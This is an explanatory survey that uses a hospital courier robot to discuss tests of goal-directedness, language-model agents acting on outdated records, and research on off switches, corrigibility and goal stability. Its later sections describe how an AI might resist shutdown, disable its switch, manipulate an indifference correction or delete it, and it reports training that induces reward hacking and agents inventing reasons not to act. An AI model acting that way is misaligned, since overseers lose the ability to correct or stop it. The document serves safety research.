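Psychologists developed ways to tell whether an animal acts to get a result or out of habit. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* explains that an action classically counts as goal-directed if it depends on the current value of its outcome and on the causal link between the action and that outcome. Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson called these the desire criterion and the belief criterion.

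Outcome devaluation tests whether an action depends on desire for its outcome. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a typical design, in which an animal learns to press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter lets it have its fill of one of these, then offers both actions again. A goal-directed animal now prefers the action that produced the other food. Experimenters usually give no food during this test, because the animal could otherwise learn the new value of each action from its results, as the courier did over its 22 trips. Some rats in Gordon Allport's survey would have failed this test, because they performed a hungry rat's habit when they were full.

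Contingency degradation tests for belief by also giving the animal food when it does nothing. The animal still wants the food, but pressing the lever now makes less difference to whether it gets any. *Controlling one's world* describes a version in which marmosets learned two actions that each produced a different juice. In some sessions, the free juice was the same as the juice an action earned. The experimenters counted the marmosets as goal-directed if they responded less in these sessions than in sessions that left the link between action and juice intact. This comparison controls for the possibility that any free juice makes marmosets work less.

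The surgeons' cancellation is closer to this second test, since the robot still wants patients to get blood and the only change is that the trip no longer helps them get it. But contingency degradation gives the animal hours of experience with the new arrangement, during which stored action values could also adjust, so it doesn't test whether information alone would make the animal stop.

An animal or person that keeps up a learned behaviour may still have a reason for it. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* discusses an experiment in which smokers who had just had a cigarette still chose to work for tobacco more than 40% of the time. That could be habit, but smokers know that they will want another cigarette later. Experimenters have to check that they have removed the whole reason for a behaviour before they call it a habit.

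Both tests also usually change the immediate result of an action, so an agent with a successor representation can pass them without planning. Ida Momennejad and colleagues designed a task that distinguishes planning from the use of a successor representation. In each of twenty games, 58 people watched two three-step sequences of pictures that ended in different rewards. They then saw only the later steps, with either the rewards or the links between the steps swapped, and rated the two starting pictures again. Either swap reversed which starting picture was better. A planner should adjust equally well to both swaps, while someone relying on stored action values should adjust to neither. People changed their ratings after both swaps, but more so when the rewards had moved. A mixture of planning and a successor representation fits this pattern.

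In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) extended the task to 520 people, half of whom drank at risky levels. Participants learned the best of four paths through ten states, then practised only the later part of the route, where something had changed. They then returned to the start and made five choices without feedback. Among 130 low-risk drinkers in a setting unrelated to alcohol, the odds of switching to the new best path were about 1,200 times as high after a change in reward as after a change in where actions led. When the change was in where actions led, people switched no more often than in a control condition that gave them no reason to switch.

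One result doesn't fit the ordinary successor representation. When a large new reward appeared in a state that people had rarely visited, they found it about as easily as any other changed reward. The courier that underrated ward 9 would not have done so. Musial and colleagues suggest that people may have stored where paths would lead if they chose at random, perhaps from the first few trials, when the experimenters made them try every path. A planner that learns about rewards faster than about connections could also produce the result. Musial and colleagues think the first explanation is more likely but can't exclude the second. If the second is right, people did have a belief to revise and were slow to revise it.

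### Three explanations for one pointless trip

When a courier keeps going to ward 4 after the cancellation, it may have any of three faults:

- a *stale belief*: the robot still represents ward 4 as needing blood;
- a *stuck plan*: the robot has revised that belief, but the change hasn't reached the plan it is carrying out;
- an *independent motive*: something now drives the trip that doesn't depend on the belief.

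To find the fault, an engineer can ask the robot whether ward 4 needs blood, then erase its current plan and have it plan again:

| Fault | Answer about ward 4 | After planning again |
|---|---|---|
| Stale belief | Needs blood | Sets off for ward 4 |
| Stuck plan | Doesn't need blood | Goes somewhere useful |
| Independent motive | Doesn't need blood | Sets off for ward 4 |

A robot with a stored action value belongs in the last row if another part of it can answer the question. Its motive will fade over 22 trips, but a new final desire to visit ward 4 doesn't have to fade.

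For a language-model agent, an answer to a question is weaker evidence of what it believes. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a forum post, argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check. Such an agent may answer a question correctly and still act on the old information. Researchers therefore need to measure the belief in several ways.

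### Acting on an outdated record

A language-model agent usually learns what it has already done from a written history, which may be wrong. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents just after they had changed a database. They then varied two things independently: whether the database really contained the change, and whether the history reported that the change had succeeded. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, took over from there and completed this share of the tasks:

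| | History reports success | History reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The change is in the database | 49% | 38% |
| The change is missing | 28% | 45% |

A false report in either direction made the agents perform worse. When the change was missing but the history falsely reported success, they still repeated the request in 53% of runs, so they didn't rely on the history alone. When the change was present, a false report of failure led Claude Sonnet 5 to add a duplicate entry in about half of the runs where that could happen, compared with 4% after a true report of success. Differences in wording between the two reports may explain part of this effect. These agents mostly had stale beliefs, and repeating a request is a sensible response to a report that it failed.

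In a second experiment, an agent had entered a wrong value. When a truthful note named the mistake and gave the right value, the next model got 66% of the remaining items right, up from 51%. Rewriting the history to show that the agent had entered the right value all along lowered the share from 50% to 44%, because the wrong value was still in place. Similarly, deleting a mistaken delivery from the courier's log would leave the blood on the wrong ward.

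Correcting one entry may not be enough if the agent has drawn other conclusions from it. Many agents write general rules from their past runs and consult them later. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how the content of a faulty rule can persist after the rule is deleted. Suppose the courier stores the rule "ward 4 needs blood at nine". It follows the rule for a month, then reads its log of those trips and writes a second rule, "the nine o'clock delivery goes to ward 4". Deleting the first rule leaves the log and the second rule in place. A reason-maintenance system would have recorded that the second rule depended on the first, but these memories usually don't.

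Wang and colleagues tested an agent that keeps only records of its past runs, writes new guidance for each task and discards that guidance afterwards. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, an agent using the model Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 53% of new tasks this way, compared with 34% when it stored its rules. The advantage was smaller or absent in some other combinations of model and task. In the experiments, later faulty rules were associated with earlier ones, which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. The new guidance can also repeat an old mistake, since the agent still reads records of actions it took for bad reasons.

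### Knowing better and carrying on

The clearest evidence of stuck plans comes from agents that used a broken search tool. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents questions to answer in at most eight actions. In some runs, the search tool returned only irrelevant paragraphs. The researchers asked the model whether the latest result was useful, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the question and answer stayed out of the agent's context. The models correctly judged the broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time.

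The agents rarely acted on these judgements. After five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B stopped to answer only 1 of 292 questions and kept searching on the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped to answer in only 1 of 284 cases, yet when the researchers made it answer at that point, it was right 114 times.

An agent that judges one result useless may still expect the tool to help, since a better query might work. Zhang and colleagues therefore also asked the models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering. The original instructions didn't mention the limit on actions, so an agent might have thought that further searches had no downside. But when the instructions did state the limit, the smaller models mostly waited until the last action. Doubling the limit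 moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth.

Zhang and colleagues also compared agents at the same step, some that had received nothing useful and others that had received a useful result earlier. If agents stop because useless results pile up, the first group should stop more often. In the four open models, it stopped 2 to 11 percentage points less often. When, after five useless results, the surrounding software removed every option except answering, the first group stopped 33 to 37 points more often. Writing the same rule into the instructions worked only partly. It may therefore be safer to have a program cancel the courier's route than to tell the robot to cancel it when the reason has gone.

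*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) comes closer to changing a belief behind a finished plan. An agent reasoned about which files were locked and planned what to do with them. The experimenters then changed the stated status of one file in the finished reasoning and let the agent act. When the status changed from unlocked to locked, the agent using Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 41 of the 42 cases where the original reasoning had led it to, and the agent using Qwen3.5-9B did so in all 30. No agent moved a file it had planned to leave alone after the status was changed from locked to unlocked. One edited text listed a file as unlocked but still contained a later instruction not to touch it.

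This resembles the AgentSpeak courier, which checked for an operation only when it chose its plan. However, the edit may not have fully changed the belief. In Qwen3-8B, a score for which status the model attributed to the file fell from 8.8 to 2.5, but only a negative score would have meant that the model now attributed the other status to it. The rest of the text also still supported the old plan, so the agent had conflicting evidence.

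One can also try to measure how badly an action fits an agent's beliefs. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, decoded where the model gpt-oss-20b took itself to be in a small maze, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is then

value expected from the best action − value expected from the chosen action

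with both expectations taken over the decoded belief. Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Its decoded position became less certain over the same period, so a sharper belief doesn't explain the improvement. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and moved into the wall anyway.

The gap is only as reliable as the values used to calculate it. Okcu and colleagues' value model predicted 45% of the choices the agent made after reasoning, compared with about 25% for random guessing among four directions. Some apparent failures to act on a belief could therefore be errors in the inferred desires.

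Agents fail in similar ways on everyday tasks over longer periods. In *OptionWorld*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six agents manage simulated household and work matters for 60 days. In 35.5% of the failures in runs the researchers could check, the agent's last input before the deadline still contained the key facts. Sometimes the agent had invented a reason not to act. After one rejected request, an agent noted that it had to wait for another record, which nobody had asked for, and it was still waiting days later. When the researchers supplied a note that wrongly banned contact and then corrected it, the agents resumed the enquiries that the rules allowed, which shows that their inaction had depended on the false belief and not on an independent motive.

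### Motives that may not need the belief

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b in mazes with a key and a locked door, and in others with a key but no door, where the key was useless. The agent always collected the key when there was a door. When there was no door, it still collected the key in 17% of 100 runs, and 75% of its wasted moves took it towards the key.

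The model may have learned from games and stories that keys are worth collecting, and the habit may persist where keys have no use. But these agents never had a reason to collect the key in the maze without a door, so they weren't continuing a behaviour after losing the reason for it. They may also have collected the key because they wrongly believed it had some use.

Goal persistence is a separate issue. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models. In each of 144 rounds, the player chose one of six potions and tried to brew it by guessing the recipe. People explored the potions gradually, and their approaches varied. Most of the models either found one recipe and kept using it or performed surprisingly badly, and separate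 runs of the same model varied little. Asking the models to reason first, or to play a student in the experiment, made little difference.

The recipes never changed, though, so a model that kept brewing the same potion still succeeded every time. The experiment shows that these models repeat goals that work, but it doesn't show that they pursue goals that have stopped making sense. It would be relevant to the courier example if the experimenters had told the players halfway through that their favourite potion had become worthless.

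### Changing a belief by training

If a model's actions depend on its beliefs, training it to believe something else should change what it does. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* with false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the fact was true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and ordinary web text.

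The researchers asked the trained model about cakes and also gave it related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, where they checked which temperature it used. Across 24 facts, the models usually acted on the new belief unless it was absurd. They also mostly defended it in debate and when the researchers warned them that they had been trained on something false. Putting the false fact in an unmodified model's instructions also changed its actions, but the model often gave up the fact when challenged. Edits to individual facts in the network's weights mostly failed to carry over to tasks like the oven code.

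Some beliefs took hold only in part. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text, so neither result would have predicted the other. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found similarly uneven effects on political opinions. Training on liberal or conservative conversations had less effect on questions further from the training topics, but it still influenced a separate task that measured gender bias.

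Changing a belief in the middle of a decision can also change the final choice. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) inserted an internal state representing a belief the model had not acted on into the model's computation, which steered the final choice towards that belief significantly more often than chance. Okcu and colleagues, by contrast, got only limited control over actions by editing internal states during reasoning. Transplanting the written reasoning from another decision did redirect the action. An edit may fail to change an action because it missed the states the model uses, as happened with edits along the directions that best decoded a small network's beliefs.

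The oven experiment shows that a new belief can influence an action, but the changed belief affected only *how* the model did its task. The model still had reason to write the code because nobody had removed the belief that made the task worth doing.

Training a model on documents may change its goals as well as its beliefs. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on texts that discussed whether Anthropic's model Claude tends to exploit flaws in how its work is scored. The texts contained no examples of this behaviour, yet training on them could make it more or less common. The models may have learned a fact about Claude and acted on it, or the training may have changed their goals. The preliminary results don't show which happened, so an engineer who implants a belief should also check the agent's other goals.

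### Testing for a sole reason

None of these experiments removes the one belief that supports an action and then checks for all three faults. The experiment with the broken search tool comes closest, because the belief that searching would help was the main reason to search, and the researchers measured judgements, estimates and actions separately. But the agents learned only gradually that the tool was broken, and at any point another search might have worked. The experiment that edited the file status changed a single fact, but left the old plan in the reasoning.

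In a direct test with a language model running the courier, the experimenters should tell the model to get blood to patients who need it rather than to visit ward 4, since an order to go there would give it a second reason to go. The robot should set off because of the operation and learn of the cancellation on the way, while it can still make the delivery. The experimenters would then check its belief indirectly, perhaps by asking it to list the wards that need blood. If the list omits ward 4 and the robot keeps heading there, they could restart it with the same information but no plan.

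They would also need a second group of robots that know that the ward's refrigerator is empty. These robots should carry on after the cancellation. A robot that turns back whenever it receives a cancellation would pass the test in the first group and fail it in the second.

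## An agent that defers only because it is uncertain

Suppose ward 4's refrigerator is nearly empty and ward 6's is full, and the courier robot comes up with its own plan to move some blood from ward 6 to ward 4. Its final desire is to do what the hospital's staff would want, but it isn't sure they would want this. The dispatcher would know, so the robot proposes the plan and waits for an answer. It waits only because it believes the plan might be bad.

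Some AI researchers hope that AI systems will let people switch them off if the systems are uncertain whether their plans are good. But if a system becomes sure that its plan is good, it loses its reason to defer.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with a plan that is worth *U* to a person. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but doesn't know *U*. It can act at once, which is worth *U*, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

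A rational person who knows *U* lets the robot go ahead if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative. Deferring is therefore worth *U* or 0, whichever is higher. Compared with the best the robot can do alone, it gains

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

This can't be negative, because max(*U*, 0) is never lower than *U* or 0. If the robot would otherwise act, deferring makes a difference only when the plan is bad, and the gain is

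P(*U* < 0) × E[−*U* | *U* < 0]

which is the loss the robot expects the person to prevent. If the robot would otherwise switch itself off, the gain is the benefit it expects the person to save. Either way, the gain shrinks to nothing as the robot becomes certain whether *U* is positive or negative, unless the stakes grow as the doubt shrinks.

Suppose the courier's plan is worth either 10 or −10:

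| Probability that the plan is good | Act at once | Defer to a dispatcher who is always right | Defer to a dispatcher who is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

If the robot is 0.6 confident that its plan is good, acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. The fallible dispatcher approves 95% of good plans and 5% of bad ones, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 5.5. At 0.99, the robot does better by acting alone. When a good plan gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot prefers to defer only while it thinks it is more likely than the dispatcher to be wrong, which here means while its confidence is below 95%.

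Higher stakes can restore the reason to defer. If a bad plan were worth −1,000, a robot that was 99% confident its plan was good would expect −0.1 from acting and about 8.9 from deferring to the fallible dispatcher.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a robot should always defer. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. Deferring can be better than both of the robot's other options only if the person's decision is evidence about *U*, which a random decision would not be.

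### What the robot has to believe about the person

The robot might mishear a correct answer from the dispatcher. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that a noisy channel can remove the incentive to defer even when the person is perfectly rational. If the robot mishears one answer in twenty, the last column of the table applies again.

Neth also questions whether the robot would want the information. The proof assumes that the robot maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by conditioning. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse free information because the information could mislead it. A real agent also has reason to doubt that it will always condition exactly, because exact conditioning is so hard to compute.

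The robot may also know things that the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an AI that is about to run some code to delete files. The person knows whether the computer has the old or the new operating system, and the AI knows which system the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

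| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the person should approve only on the new system, which gives an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair does better if the AI runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new one. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So even when the person is perfectly rational, the best policy sometimes has the AI act without asking. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer. They also find cases in which giving the person more information makes the AI defer less.

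### Uncertainty about the wrong thing

An AI can be uncertain about what people want and still see no reason to obey them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. The AI considers the two values equally likely. But in 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the AI thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It then takes the risky action whatever the person tells it, because both values are higher than 1.

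The error causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. The person can gain at most 2 in the other cases, so they lose on average. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty AI assigns a value of at least 2 to continuing and 0 to shutting down.

If the programmers instead hard-code the AI to obey a shutdown command, the person can ask for the safe action and shut the AI down if it does something else. The person then gets 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. But if the AI can avoid the situation in which the command works, the faulty version does so, and the person loses on average again. A large reward for shutting down makes the AI shut down even when it is working properly.

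*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) had already raised a similar worry about a hypothetical AI that maximises people's inner satisfaction but isn't sure what produces it. The AI would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, argued that uncertainty may not be enough to make an agent defer, even while the agent is still uncertain. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* explains the argument with an AI that thinks any of three utility functions could be right and that people know which one is.

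For the courier, these might be three standards for sharing out scarce blood. The robot starts to apply the first, sees staff walking towards its off switch, and concludes that the first is wrong. It now gives each of the other two a probability of 0.5. Suppose a compromise between them would score 4 under either standard, while the staff would score 7 without the robot because they know which standard is right. Then the robot should let them switch it off.

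But the robot may also be able to avoid the switch, find out which standard is right by watching the staff, and then apply it. If it expects this to score 9, it should resist being switched off. A robot that expects to learn more later can therefore have a reason to avoid being switched off now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their game, where the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

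The robot defers only because it thinks people's behaviour reflects the right standard. If a designer made it believe that it could learn nothing from watching people, it would lose its reason to defer. Giving the robot a question that no evidence can settle would not help either, because it would average over the possible answers and act as if it had one fixed utility function.

The argument doesn't show that every such robot will resist. A courier that expected to do more than 2 points of damage while learning would do better to accept the shutdown. If it would end up with the staff's own standard, its resistance might do little harm. The danger is that its way of learning could lead it to the wrong standard with just as much confidence. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an imaginary AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips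 in people's favourite colour. It isn't sure what that colour is, but finding out won't teach it that people don't want the paperclips.

### Keeping some of the uncertainty

A robot that stops waiting once it is confident enough is motivationally consistent, like the courier that turned back when the surgeons cancelled the operation. The engineer wanted this consistency in the courier, but here it means the dispatcher loses control of a robot that may be confident and wrong. She can't solve the problem by making the robot slower to stop doing things it no longer has a reason to do, because it would then also carry blood to an empty operating theatre.

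The designer could instead keep the agent from becoming certain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) raises the possibility of choosing an agent's initial probabilities so that they favour deferring. According to *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), a robot whose model leaves out some of what people care about obeys too little, while one whose model includes irrelevant features as well as the relevant ones obeys more.

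Suppose the engineer stops the courier's confidence from rising above 0.9. Acting then seems to be worth 8 and deferring to the fallible dispatcher 8.5, so the robot defers. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often its plans are really good:

| Share of plans that are good | True value of acting | True value of deferring | Effect of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | −0.4 |
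| 80% | 6 | 7.5 | +1.5 |

The cap helps an overconfident robot but makes a well-informed one less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off, and they find that the robot is most valuable when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. The cap also makes the robot's probability less like a belief, because once it reaches 0.9, further supporting evidence no longer raises it.

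Arbital's page suggests looking for a more complicated belief. The AI would believe that its reasoning about its goal will go wrong whatever evidence it considers, and that people's attempts to switch it off are a sign of this. The page compares this to a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells you that whichever of two cities you choose will be the wrong one. Nobody knows whether any solution to the puzzle would help build such an AI.

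### Stopping a belief from affecting motivation

Indifference methods leave the agent's beliefs alone and change its utilities so that a particular belief no longer matters. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines someone holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. An ordinary AI would try to take control of the detonator first. Armstrong wanted an AI that valued being blown up exactly as much as not being blown up, so that it would have no reason to try.

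For the courier, the method adjusts the utility of every outcome in which someone presses the off switch:

new utility = old utility − expected utility if someone presses it + expected utility if nobody does

If the robot expects 9.8 when nobody presses the switch and 0 when someone does, the correction adds 9.8 to the outcomes with a press. The robot now expects 9.8 either way, so it gains nothing by guarding the switch. It can still correctly believe that the dispatcher will probably press the switch.

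An engineer could get similar behaviour by making the robot certain that nobody will press the switch. The forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* objects that this makes an AI "believe impossible things", and that the AI might work out what had happened and change its beliefs back. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proves that the two approaches can produce identical choices. An agent that gets the same fixed reward whenever some event happens behaves as if the event were impossible, provided it can't influence the event's probability. Here too, choices alone don't show whether an agent has an odd belief or an odd utility.

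The method can also cover a change of task. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. It gives everybody a wristband so that it can earn more at the bar. A correction at the changeover cancels the later gain from the extra wristbands, so the robot goes back to giving them only to people who look old enough.

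Soares and colleagues found two serious problems with indifference. Before anyone presses the switch, the agent acts exactly as if nobody ever will. If the courier programs a second robot, it won't spend any time giving that robot a working switch.

The agent may also use the switch to "manage the news". Suppose it will get 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the switch whenever the coin lands tails. The switch would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads. Since the agent evaluates its plans as if the switch will stay unpressed, it now expects 10, even though the arm doesn't make heads more likely. Armstrong and O'Rourke's proof doesn't cover this case, because the agent can influence whether the switch gets pressed.

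The correction may not last either. Armstrong and O'Rourke admit that an agent could delete their correction without gaining or losing expected reward, so it has no reason to keep it. In a simple version that Carey tested, the agent got compensation only once it reached the place where the switch worked, and it went around that place if doing so earned even a trivial reward.

### A second reason to defer

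The robot could also have a reason to defer that doesn't depend on its uncertainty, just as the second courier had both the refrigerator and the operation as reasons. Carey suggests a small shutdown module that programmers can check rigorously and that works even if they have made large mistakes elsewhere. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it.

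*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. An agent can give shutdown commands strict priority by first comparing its options on whether they obey the command, and considering the task only to break ties. Being 99% sure of its plan would then give the courier no reason to ignore a command to stop. But Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to protect its shutdown behaviour at all costs might waste resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

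*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also makes deference a separate value for the agent. It proves that such an agent accepts correction in a single round of the game with partial information. An agent that learns these values with small errors may sometimes break the safety rules, but the probability has an upper limit. The proof that the agent also benefits people assumes that they are reasonably vigilant.

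Training might produce a similar motive without anyone writing it down. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an argument by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make deference stable. This would help the courier only if training gave it a final desire to let the dispatcher decide. If the courier learned only that the dispatcher is usually right, its reason to defer would still be a belief it could later give up.

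## Whether final goals survive a better picture of the world

In the examples so far, only derived desires have lapsed, such as the courier robot's desire to visit ward 4. Learning more about the world might also change its final desire that patients get the blood they need. An engineer who gives the robot a better model of the hospital would like to know whether it will keep that final desire.

### Any goal with any intelligence

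The usual starting point is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) defines in *The Superintelligent Will* as the claim that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means. A highly intelligent AI might therefore want only to count grains of sand. The word "almost" allows for exceptions, since a very simple machine cannot hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine with a strong desire to be unintelligent may not stay intelligent.

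The Humean theory of motivation supports the orthogonality thesis, because if beliefs alone never motivate, gaining knowledge can't force an agent to acquire a new desire. But Bostrom argues that the thesis doesn't depend on the Humean theory. Even if believing an act to be good could motivate an agent by itself, as it would if desires were beliefs about what is good, a very intelligent agent might have another desire strong enough to override that belief, or might never acquire the belief. It might even be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

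The goal doesn't have to be reasonable either. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning.

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower thesis, which leaves out goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use. The defence has three steps:

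1. *Agents that could exist in theory.* AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, maximises whatever reward it is given. It could design a smaller agent with the same goal that fits into the real world. Anyone who denies that a clever agent with goal G can exist must believe that this design would always fail, and that a society with a million years and every reason to build such an agent would fail too.
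2. *Human-level AIs.* If people can build these at all, they can probably give them the goals that people have, which vary enormously. They could extend the range by joining two programs, one that wants to survive and one that erases the first unless it serves G.
3. *Superhuman AIs.* If people can build an "oracle" that accurately predicts the results of actions, they can connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI asks about each option and takes the one that best serves G.

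The third step resembles Bengio's plan for a Predictor with a separate scaffold, and both assume that an accurate forecaster needs no particular goal of its own. Armstrong acknowledges that the argument makes the thesis more likely to hold for agents people could build, but doesn't prove it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum post, argues that people discussing the thesis shift from claims about what is possible to claims about what is likely, and cites Armstrong's paper as an example.

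Even if Armstrong is right, that doesn't answer the engineer's question, because he sets aside whether intelligence and goals can vary freely within one agent over time. A simple robot and a clever one can both want patients to get blood, but making the simple robot clever might still change what it wants.

### Reasons to keep a goal

Bostrom also argues that agents have a reason to preserve their final goals. If the courier still wants patients to get blood next year, it will probably deliver more blood then. So letting anyone replace that desire would be a mistake by the courier's present standards. The argument applies only to final desires.

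Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* illustrates the stability of goals with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people because he expects that people would then die. The page also considers the objection that this argument would make every belief as stable as every goal, since someone who thinks the sky is green expects a future self who thinks it is blue to be wrong. But an agent that understands how light reaches its sensors will want to look at the sky and believe what it sees. An agent that wants paperclips has no similar reason to let a sensor reading determine whether it keeps wanting them.

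There are exceptions. Bostrom points out that an agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or might want to become more compassionate. It might also delete part of its utility function to save memory. If the courier's utilities include a long list of snakebite antidotes but the hospital never sees snakebites, the list may not be worth storing.

Arbital distinguishes a weak orthogonality thesis, that agents with any achievable goal are possible, from a strong one, that such agents need be no more complicated or defective than their goals require. If aliens paid us a million dollars per paperclip, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make many of them, so an agent that simply wanted paperclips should have no special difficulty either. But the page accepts that some designs limit which goals an agent can have, and that under some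 designs the goals may shift as the agent gets smarter. It also reports that Paul Christiano takes seriously the possibility that only some goals can stay stable in a powerful AI, perhaps excluding the ones people would most like it to have.

### An agent that reads its own code

An agent that can inspect itself might come to doubt its goal. Suppose the courier looks through its program for ways to work better and finds the line that assigns utilities. It realises that people wrote this line and may have written it badly, but it can't work out what it *ought* to want from facts about its code. One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent in this position would have to decide for itself what to want, and might decide to find out what its designers really meant.

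A robot that inspects its own code does so by running that code. If the program picks whatever action leads to the most deliveries, it will evaluate rewriting its utility line by the number of deliveries that would follow. It may understand that its designers meant something else, but knowing this doesn't change the standard by which it chooses. Similarly, if you learned that aliens had designed humans to torture their families, and that a copying error in our DNA made us love them instead, you wouldn't ask the aliens to correct the error.

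A courier robot whose final desire is to do what the hospital's staff would want *would* question the line, because a mistake in it could lead the robot to do something they don't want. But the robot already has that desire, so the objection assumes the motive it was supposed to produce.

However, the reply works best for an agent that already has a definite goal. A trained network may contain many competing tendencies and no line of code that assigns utilities. If such a system starts to reflect, its conclusions could determine its goals, and we can't predict those conclusions from either the objection or the reply.

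### When the thing wanted is missing from the new model

A goal can also become undefined without anyone questioning it. An agent's utilities refer to things in its model of the world, and a better model may not contain those things. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, where an ontology is the set of things that exist in a model. For example, an agent with a classical model of physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If someone replaces its model with a quantum one without atoms, the agent can no longer evaluate anything.

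De Blanc considers defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. But the designers care about the room, not the thermometer, and an agent that wants a certain reading may tamper with the thermometer. De Blanc instead translates the old utilities into the new model. A map φ gives each new state *s*′ a probability of corresponding to each old state *s*, and the new utility is the average

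U′(*s*′) = Σ φ(*s* | *s*′) × U(*s*)

To find φ, the method uses a second map, from the old model to the new one. It translates a new state into the old model, predicts an action's effect there, and translates the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The method makes the same comparison in the other direction and for sensor readings, and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

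In de Blanc's example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map that de Blanc's program found. The last column adds a different goal, standing on the third of the four old squares:

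| New square | Matching old squares | Utility if the goal is the right-hand end | Utility if the goal is old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
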